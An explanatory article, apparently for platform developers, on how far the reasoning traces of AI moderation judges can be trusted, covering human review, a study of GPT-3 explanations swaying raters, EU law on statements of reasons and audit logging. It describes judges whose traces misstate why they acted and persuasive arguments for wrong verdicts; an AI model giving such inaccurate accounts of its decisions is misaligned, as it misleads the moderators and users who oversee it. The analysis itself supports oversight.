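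The judge's explanation doesn't have to be reliable, because the developer can test it quickly. They add a sentence to rule 1 that allows names without addresses, then run the judge on the same post several times. If the verdict changes to "allowed", the new sentence works, whatever caused the old verdict. If it doesn't, the developer has spent a few minutes learning that the explanation was a poor guide.

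One post isn't enough for this test. The sentence that lets the thank-you note through might also let through "Dana Reed, the house with the blue door on Mill Lane", which identifies her home without a street number. The developer should compare verdicts before and after the change on labelled posts that weren't used in the rewriting.

### Choosing what people review

The sample output from ROOST and OpenAI includes a field for the judge's confidence, and they expect gpt-oss-safeguard to pick out cases that need human judgment. A trace can serve this purpose even if it misdescribes the judge's reasons, as long as it indicates how likely the verdict is to be wrong. A contradiction between trace and verdict is a good reason to send a case to a person. But stated confidence ranked verdicts badly when Chegini and colleagues tested it, so confident wording is a poor reason to skip human review.

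The mistakes that remain are in the verdicts nobody reviews. Suppose a judge makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts, and the platform's checks send 1,000 verdicts to moderators, including 200 of the mistakes. The moderators find that a fifth of the verdicts they review are wrong, so the checks seem to work, but the other 200 mistakes are among the 9,000 verdicts they don't review. If they also read a random 300 of those, they would find about seven mistakes and learn that the checks miss many.

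ROOST and OpenAI also advise developers to write an escalation path for ambiguous cases into the policy. Policy writers can then define some of the doubtful cases in advance, so less depends on how sure the judge sounds.

### How explanations affect reviewers

A bad argument in a trace can persuade a moderator who reads it before ruling on a post. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, measured this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They took 100 tweets that three annotators had each labelled hateful or normal, with 25 tweets for each possible split of the votes. For each tweet, GPT-3 generated an argument that it was hateful and a separate argument that it wasn't, each in a short version and a step-by-step version. It also generated a note on the tweet's context from a prompt that didn't specify which label to defend.

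The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through two crowdwork sites. For each tweet, three people saw no explanation, and a different group of three saw each of seven explanations or pairs of explanations. Everyone rated the tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

| What the raters saw | Average for normal tweets | Average for hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
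| Short argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it isn't | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument that it isn't | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Note on context | 2.82 | 4.05 |

Short arguments for the wrong label worked about as well as short arguments for the right one. On normal tweets, arguing that the tweet was hateful raised the average rating by 0.48, and arguing that it wasn't lowered the average by 0.43. Step-by-step arguments moved ratings much more when they defended the right label (by 0.43 and 0.47) than when they defended the wrong one (by 0.09 and 0.15), and the two smaller changes could be due to chance. Spelling out a bad argument may expose its weaknesses.

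One of the tweets told readers to "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the author's tweets. GPT-3 generated a short argument that the tweet was hateful because it downplayed Nazi ideology, which is nearly the opposite of what the tweet meant. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others who read GPT-3's argument rated it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority changed from "not hateful" to "hateful".

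The raters' judgments of soundness didn't protect them from misleading arguments. For normal tweets, they rated the short argument that the tweet was hateful 3.49 out of 5 for soundness, and the short argument that it wasn't 3.14. Many of these tweets contain slurs, which may make an accusation of hate easier to believe. A moderator's impression that a trace is logical therefore can't replace checking it against the post and the policy.

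The paper's main result, that explanations can cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, is hard to interpret. Wang, Hee and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified when most raters with an explanation disagreed with most raters without one, so an explanation that corrected the unaided raters' mistake would count as misleading. The two groups also contained different people, and half the tweets already had split votes, so two groups without explanations would have disagreed on some of them. The study had no second unaided group to measure how many. The changes in average ratings are better evidence because the ratings mostly moved in the direction the explanation argued for.

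These results may not apply to a platform's own moderators. The raters weren't experts, and GPT-3 is much weaker than the models behind current judges. A better model should make fewer mistakes but may defend them more convincingly. The annotators who relabelled disputed cases for GuardReasoner in 2025 read a newer model's explanations, but the relabelling wasn't designed to distinguish good explanations from persuasive ones. A platform could test whether the results apply by repeating the GPT-3 experiment with its own judge and staff, and adding a second unaided group.

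### Explanation first or decision first?

Wang, Hee and colleagues recommend showing reviewers both arguments, which protects them from a one-sided case. But when reviewers saw the two short arguments side by side, their average ratings were almost identical to those given with no explanation, which suggests that reading the arguments made little difference on average. The step-by-step pair changed fewer labels, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it rated the tweet without scrolling to the end.

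A platform could instead have moderators rule on a post before they see the judge's verdict or trace. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and a moderator working alone is right nine times out of ten. The moderator would clear 90 of the 100 harmless posts, but also 90 of the 900 that break the rules. They would then read the judge's trace only for these 180 disagreements, and decide again. If they read the traces first, they would have to read all 1,000, and might accept some of the 90 wrong flags they would have overturned on their own.

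Deciding first also has drawbacks. The moderator has to read every post closely without help, which takes time and exposes them to more disturbing material. With the trace, they could go straight to the address in a long post. In the example, ten harmless posts also stay blocked because the moderator and the judge make the same mistake, so nobody looks at the trace.

Reading the judge's explanation first seems reasonable when a mistake is easy to reverse and the explanation mainly saves the reviewer from searching. Deciding before reading it is probably worth the extra time for bans, appeals and the random sample used to measure the judge's error rate, since that sample needs labels the judge hasn't influenced.

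A compromise is to show the moderator the relevant words and rule number but hide the verdict, though this could still sway them. GPT-3's notes on context weren't written to justify a label, yet they lowered the average rating of normal tweets from 3.16 to 2.82.

### What a platform owes the user

In the European Union, a service that removes a user's post must usually explain why. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers all services that host users' content, including very small ones, and applies whether the post is illegal or only breaks the service's own rules. Exceptions include deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this explanation, called a statement of reasons, as a tool that helps users understand and potentially challenge moderation decisions.

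The statement must identify the restriction and the law or rule behind it, explain why the content breaks that law or rule, and tell the user how to seek redress. It must also give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and, where applicable, information on the use of automated means, according to the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

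A raw trace would not be enough. The trace for the post about Dana Reed cites a rule and a fact, but it omits how the author can appeal and that software made the decision. If the judge had also read a complaint from Dana, the trace might reveal that she reported the post, and Article 17 requires the platform to identify a complainant only where strictly necessary. The platform needs a separate statement, for the same reasons that OpenAI advises developers to keep raw reasoning away from users. Article 17 does not prohibit software from writing that statement.

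Whether the statement must also report truthfully how the decision was made is open to interpretation. The explanation of why the post breaks the rule only has to be a sound argument, but the facts "relied on" seem to be the ones that actually led to the decision. If a moderator removed the post because of the address, the platform can honestly give that as the reason. If the judge removed the post without a moderator, and did so because of its angry tone, the address is a valid reason for removal but arguably not the one relied on.

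A platform's case for adopting a reason after a post was removed seems weak if nobody there had considered that reason beforehand, even if the reason is valid and the decision was the platform's to make.

Article 20 of the Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain to them about such a decision. The platform must send a reasoned answer and can't decide the complaint solely by automated means, so a second trace from the same judge can't settle an appeal. A moderator may read one as an argument, but approving whatever it recommends would seem to defeat the purpose of the rule. This too is an interpretation. If it is right, it would be better for the moderator to decide before reading the trace.

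### When a decision has serious effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

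Neither article mentions content moderation, so applying them to a safety judge takes some interpretation. Removing one forum post probably doesn't have a significant enough effect for either article to apply, but closing the account of someone who earns a living on a platform might.

Having a person take the final step may not be enough to avoid Article 22. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with someone. By analogy, a platform that closes an account whenever a supplier's judge gives a high score might be covered, even if an employee clicks the button to close it.

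The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what such a person can ask for. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, that score suggested her credit was very good.

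The CJEU ruled that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the refusal was based on a different assessment from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the assessment actually used.

This standard requires a report of the calculation that produced the decision, because an account of some other calculation doesn't explain it. If the same standard applied to a safety judge, the judge's raw reasoning trace would probably fall short. The trace may be too long to count as concise, and the platform can't assume that it reflects what the judge actually did, as the developers themselves warn.

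The court also suggested that, in a case like this one, it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A platform can test this by running the judge on edited versions of a user's posts. It could then tell a banned user, "The system would not have closed your account if these three posts had left out the addresses." The platform wouldn't need the trace, but it would have to test the same model and policy that made the decision, and a few edits won't reveal every influence.

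A platform also can't refuse outright to share the explanation just because it contains Dana's address or a confidential policy. A company that wants to protect other people's data or its trade secrets has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked for it may see.

### Does a rationale have audit value?

Na argues that a readable rationale is useful to an operator who wants to audit a judge, even when it doesn't change the verdict. Na suggests using a fast judge that returns only labels, then generating an inexpensive rationale afterwards only if someone requests an audit trail. Na treats this usefulness as separate from accuracy and doesn't claim that the rationale would be faithful.

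Na is right if the auditor wants to know whether the forum was justified in removing the post about Dana Reed. A rationale written a year later can be as useful for this as one written at the time, because the auditor checks the address, the rule and any exceptions, and it doesn't matter who wrote the argument. Logged rationales that nobody has checked don't show that any of the decisions were right.

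The same rationale is almost useless to an auditor who wants to know why the system acted. The model that writes it took no part in the decision. It receives the post already labelled "not allowed" and looks for a reason, so it will probably cite the address even if the judge blocked the post for its tone. It would also look for a reason if the judge had wrongly blocked the advert for the free sofa. An auditor could read many such rationales without discovering that the judge blocks angry posts. Even a trace written at the time of the decision is a doubtful record if, as Na believes, judges' reasoning mostly justifies verdicts they have already reached.

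A model's reasons can also change with the question. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), Llama-70B, a general model, gave its reasons for calling a post toxic and indicated that it needed no others. When the researchers then asked what information from outside the post was needed to justify the label, it added more reasons. According to the paper, these may have introduced a "victim blaming" angle missing from the first answer. This is only one example, but an auditor who had only the later answer could credit the model with a consideration that wasn't in its first justification.

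Na's proposal would be more useful if the platform hid the verdict from the second model and asked it to judge the post afresh. The model's answer would then be a second opinion, and any disagreement would show the auditor a case worth reading.

Ordinary software can keep a better record of why the system acted than the judge's explanation provides. ROOST's Osprey, a program that applies a platform's rules and can call gpt-oss-safeguard, logs which rule called the judge, which policy category the judge returned and the judge's rationale. The first two are records of events, but the rationale is only the judge's account. A platform should also save the policy text, model version, reasoning setting, score and threshold, and keep the post where only auditors can open it. An auditor could then run the same judge on edited versions of the post until the platform deletes the original for privacy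 reasons.

### Training another model

A developer who trains a new judge on an old judge's traces needs those traces to contain good arguments. Even a trace that describes exactly how the old judge reached its verdict may not describe how the new judge reaches its own. Checking the traces for private text, invented rules, contradictions and omissions is therefore more useful here than testing the old judge on edited posts.

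A false trace can do more damage in training than in most other uses. A moderator who believes that rule 1 forbids naming people may make one bad decision, but a judge trained on thousands of traces that contain this misreading could apply it to every post it reviews.

Developers can reward a new judge for correct labels instead of training it to copy old traces. OpenAI began training Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the gpt-oss-safeguard approach, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI reports that this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. But a reward that depends only on the verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning, as in GuardReasoner's second stage of training.
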